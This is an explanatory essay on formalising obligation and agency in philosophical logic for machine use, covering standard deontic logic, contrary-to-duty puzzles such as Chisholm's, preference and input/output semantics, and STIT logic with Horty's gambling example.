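# Formalising agency, responsibility and fairness in philosophical logic for use by machines

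## What it takes to state a moral concept in logic

Classical logic is the logic of "not", "and", "or", "if" and "all". Philosophical logic extends it to notions such as necessity, time, knowledge and obligation, or proposes rivals to it. The philosopher John Burgess describes the field as dealing with "what classical logic leaves out, or allegedly gets wrong" (quoted in Brîncuș 2013, *John P. Burgess, Philosophical Logic*). Logicians developed classical logic largely to analyse mathematical proofs, which do not involve obligations.

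Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Islamic thinkers compared obligation with necessity at least as early as the tenth century, and European thinkers did so before the fourteenth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), but it became a full branch of symbolic logic only in 1951, with the work of the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Computer scientists have since taken it up because software that drives a car or handles personal data operates under rules, and somebody has to put those rules into a form that a program can compute with. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports on a week-long seminar of logicians, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists on this task.

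### One sentence and its vocabulary

Suppose Ann has borrowed a friend's car. Classical propositional logic uses a letter for each simple sentence, so r can stand for "Ann returns the car". It can represent "Ann ought to return the car" only with a second letter, say q, which has no logical connection to r. Anyone who understands the English sentence can infer that Ann may not keep the car, but this does not follow from q.

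Deontic logic expresses obligation with a modal operator, a symbol placed in front of a sentence to form a new one. If r stands for "Ann returns the car", then O(r) means "it is obligatory that Ann returns the car". To be usable, the operator also needs a semantics, which determines when sentences containing it are true, and rules of inference, which determine which sentences may be inferred from others. Ideally, every sentence provable with the rules is true in every model of the semantics (soundness), and every sentence true in every model is provable (completeness).

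With O in hand, logicians usually define the other notions instead of adding new symbols for them:

- P(p), "p is permissible", is short for ¬O(¬p): the opposite of p is not obligatory.
- F(p), "p is forbidden", is short for O(¬p): the opposite of p is obligatory.

Something is optional if neither it nor its opposite is obligatory. We now write "Ann must not keep the car" as F(¬r), which by definition means O(¬¬r). Deriving this from O(r) requires one more rule, which allows logically equivalent sentences to replace each other after the O. The traditional definitions also need this rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, although it is easy to overlook.

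However, this translation loses something, because O(r) is a claim about a state of affairs and Ann appears only as part of it. The section on agency discusses the hard question of whether "Ann ought to do it" means the same as "it ought to be that Ann does it".

### Possible worlds

The standard semantics comes from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In the early 1960s the American philosopher Saul Kripke made truth relative to an index, so that a sentence is true or false *at* a possible world. Burgess calls the name picturesque in *Logic & Philosophical Methodology*, and Kripke emphatically rejected the idea that such worlds are something like distant planets. Here, a world completely specifies which sentences are true, much like a row in a truth table.

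Necessity is truth in all the worlds that count as possible. Obligation is truth in all the worlds that count as acceptable. More exactly, a model for obligation consists of a set of worlds, a relation that links each world to the worlds acceptable from its standpoint, and an assignment of true or false to every simple sentence at every world. Then, at a world i:

- O(p) is true if p is true in every world acceptable from i.
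- P(p) is true if p is true in at least one of them.
- F(p) is true if p is true in none of them.

One condition applies to the relation. It must be serial, which means that from every world at least one world is acceptable.

Ann's case can be modelled with three worlds. Let w0 be the actual world, and let w1 and w2 be the acceptable worlds from the standpoint of every world, including w0.

| World | Ann returns the car | The battery is full | Acceptable |
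|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | no | no | no |
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | yes |

Ann returns the car in both acceptable worlds, so O(r) is true at w0. The battery is full in only one of them, so a full battery is optional. Ann does not return the car at w0, so r is false there even though O(r) is true. Obligation differs from necessity in this respect, because whatever is necessary is true. People break their obligations, so O(p) must not imply p in a logic for ethics.

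Whoever builds the model decides which worlds count as "acceptable", because the semantics does not settle this. The same semantics would work equally well for criminal law or the rules of a tennis club.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, is the benchmark system for this semantics. It contains all the tautologies of classical logic and the rule of modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q). To these it adds three principles about obligation:

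- K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)).
- No conflicts: O(p) → ¬O(¬p).
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then O(p) is a theorem.

By K, if it is obligatory that Ann returns the car, and obligatory that she hands over the keys if she returns it, then it is obligatory that she hands over the keys. The second principle, which holds because of seriality, rules out an obligation to return the car alongside an obligation not to return it. If both obligations were in force at some world, Ann would both return the car and not return it in each acceptable world. No world is like that, but seriality requires at least one acceptable world.

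Necessitation has the odd result that it is obligatory that Ann either returns the car or does not. Hardly anyone defends this as a truth about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule mainly as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of logics, and adds that critics have contested all three principles. The ban on conflicts probably matters most for ethics, since it makes genuine moral dilemmas logically impossible. Someone who has promised two friends the same car for noon on the same day may well think they face such a dilemma.

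A short example derivation in the system starts from the premise that Ann ought to return the car and be back before noon. Let n stand for "it is before noon when Ann comes back".

1. (r ∧ n) → r. This is a tautology.
2. O((r ∧ n) → r). From line 1, by necessitation.
3. O(r ∧ n) → O(r). From line 2, by K and modus ponens.
4. O(r ∧ n). The premise.
5. O(r). From lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens.

So Ann ought to return the car. We can apply necessitation to line 1 because it is a theorem, but we could not apply it to a mere premise. Otherwise, we could derive that Ann ought to keep the car from the premise that she keeps it.

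Researchers no longer consider SDL sufficient, mostly because of puzzles about broken duties that the next section describes, and Ciabattoni and colleagues note that current methods go far beyond it. Its parts are still widely used, however. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), on using people's financial data in mental-health research, adopts O, P and F, with prohibition defined as above, and adds operators for time, such as "always". *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) stays close to the Kripke-style worlds and tracks how obligations start and stop as agents act. Other work replaces the semantics. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) counts an action as obligatory if it maximises expected deontic value, which combines how desirable the outcomes are with how likely they are, and provides axioms with proofs of soundness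 and completeness.

### What a machine can do with the formulas

Once a vocabulary has exact rules, a program can apply them. Three types of program matter for the cases that follow.

A theorem prover searches for a derivation like the one above, or checks one that a person has written, to determine whether an obligation follows from a set of rules.

A model finder searches for a situation in which all the given sentences are true. If it finds one, the sentences are consistent. It can also refute an inference by finding a counterexample, which is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The table of Ann's three worlds is a counterexample to the inference from O(r) to r.

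A model checker takes a description of a system, given as its possible states and the steps between them, and tests whether a formula holds in all the behaviour the description allows. For a car-sharing club's booking software, the formula might be "whenever a loan lasts past noon, the owner gets an alert". If a run of the system violates the formula, the checker typically returns that run.

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, show why anyone would want both a prover and a model finder. They formalised a small piece of European data-protection law in SDL, together with a company's agreement with a customer. The company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. If it processes them lawfully, it must keep them. And it has in fact processed one item, which belongs to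 a man called Peter, unlawfully. To a human reader this is an ordinary situation. The model finder found no model of it, and the prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover also derived, without any fault in its reasoning, that it is obligatory to kill Mary, another person named in the example. (With a different logic for conditional obligations the contradiction disappeared.)

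The model finder's failure would not have proved much by itself. Benzmüller and colleagues used model finders that explore only finite models, and they mention a logic of agency that requires infinite ones, for which the same kind of experiment got no useful response. A prover running out of time is equally weak evidence that a conclusion does not follow. Only a proof or a model counts, if the tool finds one. Consistency also depends on the logic, since O(p) and O(¬p) contradict each other in SDL but not in a system designed to tolerate conflicts.

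*Formal Raising* (2026) describes model-checking work by Ghosh and Smith, who build simplified models of autonomous systems in which every action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and then check the systems' behaviour against formulas about time. These formulas describe what a system will do, which is easy to confuse with what it ought to do. In a talk that Ciabattoni and colleagues summarise, the logician Guido Governatori argued that expressing legal norms in one common temporal logic either loses part of their content or gives results that contradict the law.

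### Three questions about a formal result

Suppose a program reports that Ann ought to return the car. Three separate things could be wrong with the report.

An argument is valid if its form guarantees a true conclusion whenever its premises are true. Machines are good at checking validity, which Burgess separates from whether the premises are true. He recalls the classic way to show that an argument is invalid, which is to produce a parody with the same form, obviously true premises and an obviously false conclusion.

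*Does the formula capture the concept?* If we replace line 1 of the derivation with another tautology, "if Ann returns the car, then she returns it or burns it", the same steps lead from "Ann ought to return the car" to "Ann ought to return the car or burn it". This inference is valid in SDL, but most people who hear it don't accept it. A defender can reply that the conclusion is true but misleading, just as it is misleading to say "Ann is in Paris or on the moon" when she is in Paris. The defender may be right, but no prover can settle the matter, because the dispute is about what "ought" means and not about what follows in SDL.

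In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) adopt two criteria for judging a formalisation from the logicians Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A formalisation is reliable if it never makes an intuitively incorrect argument valid, and it is more ambitious the more intuitively correct arguments it makes valid. Formalising "Ann ought to return the car" as the single letter q is about as reliable as possible but has almost no ambition. The inference about burning the car puts the reliability of O in doubt. Reinmuth (2020) reports that most authors regard it as basic that a formalisation should not make bad arguments valid, and that only some also require it not to make good arguments invalid.

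The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a more relaxed standard. He called replacing an inexact concept with an exact one "explication", and *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization* (2014) lists his four requirements for it: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity is only one of the four, so on Carnap's view a formal concept of obligation may depart somewhat from the ordinary one if it does well on the other three.

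On either standard, the machine's role is limited. People's grasp of a concept like obligation is tacit and vague, and it shifts while they work on it, so a program has nothing exact to compare the formula with. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller argue that a program can instead quickly derive many of the formula's consequences, so that people can see whether they still accept them.

A valid proof can still rest on facts that are described incorrectly. In the data-protection test, the researchers entered as an assumption that the company had processed Peter's data unlawfully. If that were false, the order to erase the data could be mistaken even if every step were valid. Benzmüller and colleagues mention using formal verification to prove that an unmanned aircraft chooses only manoeuvres that comply with the Rules of the Air. Such a proof would likewise take the aircraft's information about nearby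 traffic as given.

This last question is sometimes hard to separate from the one about concepts. The computer scientist Louise Dennis and two colleagues formalised the UK Highway Code, and Ciabattoni and colleagues record that one of the rules they met was to "be considerate to other road users". Whether a driver was considerate depends both on what happened on the road and on what "considerate" means.

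### What a formalisation has to answer to

When a formula has a surprising consequence, we can judge the formula against two standards, which can conflict. One is people's considered judgements about cases, which are moral judgements made in good conditions. For John Rawls, the American political philosopher who established the term, this meant that the person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain from the answer. The other standard is the ethical theory the formula is supposed to express, if there is one.

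Suppose someone defines the acceptable worlds as those with the greatest total happiness, and Ann would enjoy a car she has borrowed slightly more than its owner does. Under that definition, she is obliged to keep it. This is an accurate formalisation of a simple utilitarianism, but it conflicts with what nearly everybody thinks Ann ought to do. The fault, if it is one, lies in the theory rather than the formalisation. A formalisation of Kant can have the opposite problem, in that its verdicts may be sensible even though it misrepresents what Kant was committed to.

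The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes reflective equilibrium as the state someone reaches by revising principles and judgements in light of each other, and of relevant arguments and theories, until the two agree. Peregrin and Svoboda argue in *Criteria for logical formalization* that the search for an adequate formula is a search for such a state. A later section examines an attempt to turn this search into a formal procedure.

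## Obligation: what to do after breaking a duty

The data-protection rules that led to a contradiction in the previous section have the same structure as a puzzle the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. One rule requires the company to process data lawfully, and another covers what it must do if it fails to. An obligation that applies only when another has been broken is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Apologies, fines and compensation all rest on such obligations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out, so ethics and law can hardly do without them.

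### Jones and his neighbours

Chisholm's example consists of four sentences:

- It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

This is an ordinary situation. The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". If we translate the sentences into SDL as literally as possible, we can derive a contradiction:

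1. O(g). Premise.
2. O(g → t). Premise.
3. ¬g → O(¬t). Premise.
4. ¬g. Premise.
5. O(g → t) → (O(g) → O(t)). Principle K.
6. O(g) → O(t). From lines 2 and 5, by modus ponens.
7. O(t). From lines 1 and 6, by modus ponens.
8. O(¬t). From lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens.
9. O(t) → ¬O(¬t). The ban on conflicts.
10. ¬O(¬t). From lines 7 and 9, by modus ponens, which contradicts line 8.

In the translation, the O governs the whole conditional in line 2 but only the second half in line 3, and one might blame this difference for the contradiction. According to McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*, some logicians think the two conditionals should have the same form anyway. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant.

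Suppose the O governs the whole conditional in both cases, so that line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t). Line 3 then follows from O(g) by necessitation and K, because g → (¬g → ¬t) is a tautology. The same steps lead to O(¬g → t), and even to "it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he burns the neighbours' house down". Since O(g) implies O(¬g → p) for any p, a formula of this form can't express what Jones should do if he stays at home.

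If the O applies only to the second half in both cases, line 2 becomes g → O(t). In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the fact that Jones does not go proves both g → O(t) and g → O(¬t).

Dropping the ban on conflicts does not help much either. Lines 1 to 8 do not use it, so Jones would still have a duty to tell the neighbours and a duty not to, which nobody reads into the story. Worse, K and necessitation then make everything obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further problem, the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday, ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't, and then break the promise. SDL combines these into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

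The root of the trouble is that the derivation gets obligations out of conditionals in two ways. If we write O(q | p) for "q is obligatory given p", they are:

- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer O(q).
- Deontic detachment: from O(p) and O(q | p), infer O(q).

Factual detachment implies that Jones ought to keep quiet, because he is not going, while deontic detachment implies that he ought to announce his visit, because he ought to go. A logic that allows both without restriction reproduces the conflict, whatever symbol it uses for the conditional. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer describe two quite different kinds of conditional-obligation operator that logicians have proposed in response, and conclude that each captures only part of what "ought" means.

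### A letter and a robbery

Two other well-known puzzles come from inheritance, a rule derivable in SDL, and don't involve broken duties. Under this rule, if q follows logically from p, then O(q) follows from O(p). The inference from "Ann ought to return the car" to "Ann ought to return the car or burn it" was an example. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the original version in 1941, in which the duty is to post a letter. If you ought to post it, then by inheritance you ought to post it or burn it. Someone who burns the letter could apparently claim to have met the second obligation.

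In the Good Samaritan puzzle, which the logician Arthur Prior published in 1958, we infer that one part of a conjunction is obligatory because the whole conjunction is. Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed. If h stands for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "someone has robbed Smith", a natural translation is O(h ∧ r). By inheritance we get O(r), which means that it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith.

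The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda defended inheritance against the letter puzzle on pragmatic grounds. His defence is much like the one in Ann's case, that the conclusion is true but misleading. It seems a good defence, because burning the letter satisfies the weaker obligation but still violates the obligation to post it, and satisfying the first does not excuse violating the second.

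It works less well for Smith, since "it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith" sounds plainly false. Castañeda and others argued instead that the translation is wrong, because the duty to help is conditional on the robbery, while O(h ∧ r) makes the robbery part of what is obligatory. Other logicians have rejected inheritance. This blocks both puzzles, but inheritance also licenses the inference from "Ann ought to return the car and be back before noon" to "Ann ought to return the car", which most people would want to keep.

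James Forrester's 1984 puzzle combines inheritance with a broken duty. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. By factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently. Killing gently is killing, so by inheritance he ought to kill her. The puzzle is a useful test for proposed solutions to Chisholm's puzzle. For example, some of them separate the conflicting duties in time, which doesn't help here because the killing and the gentleness happen at the same moment.

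### Ranking the worlds

SDL sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every world where Jones stays at home is unacceptable, so the semantics cannot represent that staying at home without announcing a visit is better than staying at home after announcing one. In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds from better to worse. The conditional obligation O(q | p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. An unconditional obligation O(q) counts as conditional on a tautology, so it is true if q is true in all the best worlds overall.

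Four worlds are enough for Chisholm's case, with w3 as the actual one:

| World | Jones goes | Jones says he is coming | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | 1 (best) |
| w2 | yes | no | 2 |
| w3 (actual) | no | no | 3 |
| w4 | no | yes | 4 (worst) |

Jones goes in w1, the best world overall, so O(g) is true. The best world where he goes is also w1, and he announces his visit in it, so O(t | g) is true. The best world where he does not go is w3, and he keeps quiet in it, so O(¬t | ¬g) is true. The fourth sentence, ¬g, is true at w3. All four sentences are true in one model, so they are consistent.

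The four sentences are also independent, because for each one we can change the model so that it alone becomes false. With w3 still the actual world, swapping w3 and w4 in the ranking makes O(¬t | ¬g) false, swapping w1 and w2 makes O(t | g) false, and moving w3 to the top makes O(g) false. If we keep the original ranking but make w1 the actual world, Jones goes, so ¬g is false.

The same semantics handles the examples about Smith. In the best worlds nobody robs him, and in the best worlds where someone does, Jones helps him. So O(h | r) can be true without O(r) being true. It can also be true that Smith ought not to kill his mother and that, if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. But inheritance still holds, because every world where you post the letter is also a world where you post it or burn it. Ross's puzzle therefore remains, and anyone who adopts the ranking needs the pragmatic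 defence or something like it.

The most important inference that the ranking invalidates is factual detachment. In the model Jones does not go, and O(¬t | ¬g) is true, but O(¬t) is false. O(t) is true instead, because he announces his visit in the best world. So Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, although he is not. Defenders reply that he still ought to go and to say so, because breaking one duty does not release him from the duties that depend on it. Critics ask what use a conditional obligation is if one can never apply it when its condition is true.

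A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Once it is too late to go, Jones ought not to say that he is coming. McNamara and Prakken object that in Chisholm's story Jones may simply have decided not to go while there is still plenty of time, which settles nothing in this sense. (The Carmo–Jones system, which a later section uses, also counts what agents have decided as fixed.)

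*On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) discusses another proposal, which keeps the one-place O but replaces the classical "if" with a stronger conditional. Its supporters usually keep factual detachment and reject deontic detachment, arguing that "if he goes, he ought to say so" only guides someone who is actually going. Forrester's case is awkward for them because the mere fact that Smith will kill his mother would give him a duty to kill her gently, even though he could still avoid killing her.

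Another cost of the ranking concerns exceptions. From O(q | p) we can no longer infer O(q | p ∧ r), because the best worlds where p is true may all be worlds where r is false. Often this is right. I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know that it contains poison. But people also rely on rules carrying over to new circumstances when nothing interferes. The philosopher John Horty illustrated this with table manners:

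- You ought not to eat with your fingers.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
- If the host serves asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

The napkin rule should still hold when asparagus is served, but on Hansson's semantics this does not follow from these rules. The rules also have the unwanted consequence that the host ought not to serve asparagus. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but everybody does in the best of the worlds where asparagus is served, so no world with asparagus is among the best overall. Serving asparagus is therefore forbidden merely because it is an exception to the rule against eating with fingers.

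*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) solves this with a second ranking, which orders worlds by how normal they are. An obligation then depends only on the most normal worlds in which its condition holds. Asparagus is unusual, so the general ban on eating with one's fingers depends only on worlds without it, and the ban still holds. When there is asparagus, the more specific rule overrides the ban, so a guest who eats it by hand violates no obligation. The napkin rule still applies, and the host may serve what they like.

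This solution needs a way to tell exceptions from violations, because "do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently" has the same form as the asparagus rules. If the rule about gentleness overrode the ban on killing, a gentle murderer would have done nothing wrong. Parent therefore lets a specific rule override a general one only if the specific rule's condition is compatible with obeying the general rule. The asparagus rule passes this test because a guest who is served asparagus can still avoid eating with their fingers. The gentleness rule fails because its condition is killing, which the general rule forbids.

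### Norms that are neither true nor false

The ranking semantics, like that of SDL, specifies when "Jones ought to go" is true. Many philosophers think this is a mistake, because a norm can be obeyed or broken but can't be true or false. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out the problem in 1937, and Goranko, in *How deontic logic ought to be*, presents it as a dilemma. If we define logical consequence in terms of truth, as logicians usually do, nothing can follow from a norm and deontic logic is impossible. If there is a logic of norms, logical consequence must be something other than the preservation of truth. Yet people draw conclusions from norms every day. For example, if smoking is forbidden in a building and Chuck is in the building, they conclude that Chuck may not smoke.

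Part of the answer is to separate norms from statements about them. A traffic warden who says "parking here is forbidden" may be imposing a prohibition, while a passer-by who says the same words is reporting one, and the report is true or false. Von Wright thought Ross's puzzle came from confusing the two, since a norm to post a letter does not imply a norm to post it or burn it. But the distinction does not explain how a set of norms, together with the facts, determines which reports are true.

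Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, is an attempt to explain this. Their later overview, *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007), represents a norm as an ordered pair (a, x), which means that in situation a, x is required. The two parts are ordinary sentences, and classical logic applies to them. The pair itself is not a sentence, so it has no truth value, and one cannot negate it or join it to another pair with "and".

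The simplest version works in three steps. Start from a set A of facts and add everything that follows from them logically. Next, find every norm whose first part is now in the set, and collect the second parts. Finally, add everything that follows from what has been collected. If G is the set of norms and Cn(A) is the set of logical consequences of A, then:

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

The result is the set of obligations in force. A stronger version uses these obligations as further input, so that an obligation to go can trigger a norm about what to do if one goes.

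This answers Jørgensen because, although norms have no truth values, the statement "x is in the output of G, given A" is true or false, and a proof can establish which. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic in this role to a secretary who prepares information for the norms and unpacks their output, but does not make the norms.

In Chisholm's case the norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where ⊤ is a tautology, which is always true. The only fact is ¬g. With feedback, the output contains g, then t because of g, and also ¬t because of ¬g, so the contradiction returns. Without feedback the output is consistent, but it requires Jones to go and not say he is going, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

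Makinson and van der Torre's remedy is to use only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Here, any set containing (⊤, g) outputs g, which contradicts the fact that Jones does not go, so that norm is set aside and the other two stay. Of these, only (¬g, ¬t) applies, so the output is that Jones ought not to say he is coming. This is the opposite of the unconditional verdict in Hansson's model.

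*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) presents rio, a program that does such calculations by translating them into problems about whether formulas of classical logic can be true together. On Chisholm's example, rio confirmed that Jones has a duty not to tell. It also confirmed that "Jones does not help" is not in the output, so the fact that he does not help does not create an obligation not to help.

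Steen also tried the program on a real dispute. In 2020 the German constitutional court refused to follow the European Court of Justice on a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. Steen encoded the dispute as nine norms and a handful of facts. With all nine norms in force, the program produced a contradiction. Setting norms aside to avoid it gave three largest consistent sets of norms. One roughly matches the European court's position, and the other two match the German court's. A cautious user accepts only conclusions that follow from all three sets, such as that the European court had to interpret the law and not apply it, while a bolder user accepts any conclusion that follows from at least one set.

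This remedy has different drawbacks from the ranking. Jones's duty to go disappears from the output even while he is violating it, so a program would have to go back to the original list of norms to report the violation. The output also depends on how the norms are written, as Makinson and van der Torre show with rules for a holiday cottage. The cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Suppose there is a dog. If the ban on fences and dogs is a single norm, the remedy discards it, and the cottage must have a fence and a sign. If the ban is two norms, the one against fences can survive, and there are two largest consistent sets, one requiring no fence and the other requiring a fence and a sign. Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this dependence on wording is a virtue or a vice. It may be tolerable for a lawyer,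 since legislation comes in numbered clauses, but "no fence or dog" and "no fence and no dog" surely express the same moral rule.

Ross's puzzle also arises here, because the last step adds all logical consequences to the output. Since an obligation is now an output instead of a sentence, it is unclear how to express "Jones believes that he ought to go" or "Jones sees to it that Smith ought to pay". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a drawback and describes combining input/output logic with logics of knowledge and agency as far from straightforward. The ranking is easier to combine with those logics, which also use possible worlds. The two approaches are connected, though, since Parent proves that the obligation part of the two-ranking system can be translated faithfully into input/output logic with constraints.

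### Where the pressure for change came from

None of these puzzles shows that SDL is inconsistent. All of SDL's principles are true in a model with a single world that is acceptable relative to itself, so no contradiction is provable from them alone. The contradiction appears only when we add Chisholm's four sentences, and a defender of SDL could conclude that those sentences really are inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no independent reason to accept this reply. People often describe situations like Jones's and understand each other without difficulty.

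In both cases, the evidence against the logic was a judgement about an example, and its influence depended on how firmly people held that judgement. Hardly anyone doubts that Chisholm's sentences are consistent and independent, and almost all deontic logicians now agree that SDL cannot represent them. People disagree more about Ross's letter, and both of the repairs described here still allow the inference he found absurd.

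It is harder to judge whether Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, because Chisholm's story does not say whether he could still go. If he could, it is natural to say that he ought to go and tell them. If it is too late, he ought not to tell them. Makinson and van der Torre raise the same issue about the cottage, where the answer may depend on whether the owner could still give up the dog.

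## Agency: whether a gambler ought to gamble

Whether Jones ought to announce his visit seemed to depend on whether he could still go. The logics described so far cannot express this, because they have no symbol for an agent or for what an agent can do.

STIT ("sees to it that") logic adds the missing vocabulary. Its basic operator is [i], and [i]p means "agent i sees to it that p", where p is a sentence. According to van Berkel's *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff first developed the logic in 1988. Horty's *Agency and deontic logic* (2001) used it to test a common assumption of deontic logicians, that "Ann ought to return the car" means the same as "it ought to be that Ann returns the car". Horty concluded that the assumption is false, mainly because of an example involving a bet.

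### Moments, histories and choices

STIT logic treats the future as open. A model is a tree of moments, in which each moment has one past but may have several futures. A history is a complete path through the tree. "Ann will win" may be true on one history and false on another, so a sentence is true or false relative to a moment and a history. If p is true on every history through a moment, p is settled at that moment, written □p. If p is true on at least one, p is still possible, written ◇p.

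Suppose Ann has $5 and someone offers her a bet. She can keep the money, or she can stake it on the toss of a coin and end up with either $10 or nothing. Three histories pass through the moment of her decision:

| History | Ann's action | Result | Ann's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | gambles | wins | $10 |
| h2 | gambles | loses | $0 |
| h3 | keeps the money | no bet | $5 |

An agent's choices partition the histories into groups, so that each history belongs to exactly one group. Each group is one action open to the agent. Ann can gamble, which is {h1, h2}, or keep the money, which is {h3}. By acting, an agent rules out the histories in all the other groups. Ann can rule out h3 by gambling, but she cannot choose between h1 and h2.

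The formula [i]p is true on a history h if p is true on every history in the group that contains h, which means that the action i performs on h guarantees p. Let a stand for Ann, g for "Ann gambles" and w for "Ann wins". On h1, [a]g is true because g is true on both h1 and h2. Ann also wins on h1, but [a]w is false there because w is false on h2, so she does not see to it that she wins.

Oddly, this operator implies that Ann sees to it that two and two make four, because whatever is settled is true on every history and her action trivially guarantees it. A second version, deliberative STIT, defined as [i]p ∧ ◇¬p, excludes such cases by also requiring that p could have been false. Ann deliberately sees to it that she gambles, because she could have kept the money.

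Models with several agents must also satisfy a condition called independence of agents, under which no agent can remove another's options by acting at the same time. Every combination of the agents' available actions must occur in at least one history. If a bookmaker chooses between a copper coin and a silver one at the same moment as Ann decides whether to bet, there must be a history for each of the four combinations.

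If people are agents only of what their actions guarantee, it is hard to count as the agent of anything. In a review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, the philosopher Paul McNamara imagines shooting someone when a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course but did not. Nothing the shooter did guaranteed the hit, so by this standard the shooter did not see to it that the bullet hit the victim. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder". One could reply that the shooter did see to it that the victim was in grave danger, but a court would also want to hold the shooter responsible for the hit.

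### The best history is one in which Ann gambles

Horty gives each history a number for its value. "It ought to be that p", or O(p), is true at a moment if p is true on all the best histories through that moment. This is the semantics of SDL, with the best histories in place of the acceptable worlds. The assumption under test, known as the Meinong–Chisholm reduction, is that "agent i ought to see to it that p" means O([i]p).

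The reduction survives at least one older objection. Peter Geach had argued that Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so if it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger, it ought to be that Ginger dances with Fred. Fred's duty would then automatically be Ginger's too. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different sentences, and neither implies the other. (McNamara finds the reply a little strange, because Fred can guarantee a dance only if Ginger is unable to refuse.)

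The bet is harder. If only the money matters, the best history is h1, and on h1 Ann sees to it that she gambles. So O([a]g) is true, and according to the reduction Ann ought to gamble. Yet nothing in the story favours gambling over keeping the money. Bartha (2002) points out, in another review titled *Agency and Deontic Logic*, that the verdict doesn't depend on the odds and would be the same if Ann had one chance in a million of winning.

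*Session 10* (2019), lecture notes from a logic course at Ruhr University Bochum, lists further results for a bet of this kind. It ought to be that Ann wins, because she wins on h1. But it also ought to be that she does *not* see to it that she wins, because none of her actions guarantees winning.

These statements are less strange if we read O as ranking histories rather than giving advice. Someone who could pick any history would pick h1, but Ann can pick only a group of histories, and the group that contains h1 also contains h2, the worst of the three.

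### Comparing actions instead of histories

Horty's alternative borrows the idea of dominance from decision theory. It ranks the actions themselves, in five steps:

1. One set of histories is at least as good as another if every history in the first has at least as much value as every history in the second.
2. The possible circumstances, or states, are the combinations of actions open to all the other agents.
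3. Action K weakly dominates action L if, in every state, the histories that K allows are at least as good as those that L allows. K strongly dominates L if K weakly dominates L and L does not weakly dominate K.
4. An action is optimal if no other available action strongly dominates it.
5. "Agent i ought to see to it that p", written ⊙[i]p, is true if every optimal action of i guarantees p.

In the simple version of Ann's case there are no other agents, so there is only one state. Gambling may leave her with $10 or $0, and keeping the money leaves her with $5. Neither action weakly dominates the other, because gambling can turn out better or worse than keeping the money, so both are optimal. One optimal action guarantees that she gambles and the other guarantees that she does not, so ⊙[a]g and ⊙[a]¬g are both false, and Ann may do either.

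The definition does determine what Ann ought to do when one action is never worse than the other and sometimes better. If Ann also received $10 for declining the bet, keeping the money would strongly dominate gambling, so she ought to decline.

The states matter when somebody else affects the outcome. In an example from the Bochum notes, a student decides whether to study while the administration picks either a strict examiner or a lenient one. Suppose studying is worth 5 and slacking 1 with the strict examiner, and studying is worth 9 and slacking 6 with the lenient one. Comparing the two actions directly is inconclusive, because studying for the strict examiner (5) is worse than slacking for the lenient one (6). But studying is better whichever examiner the student gets, so the student ought to study.

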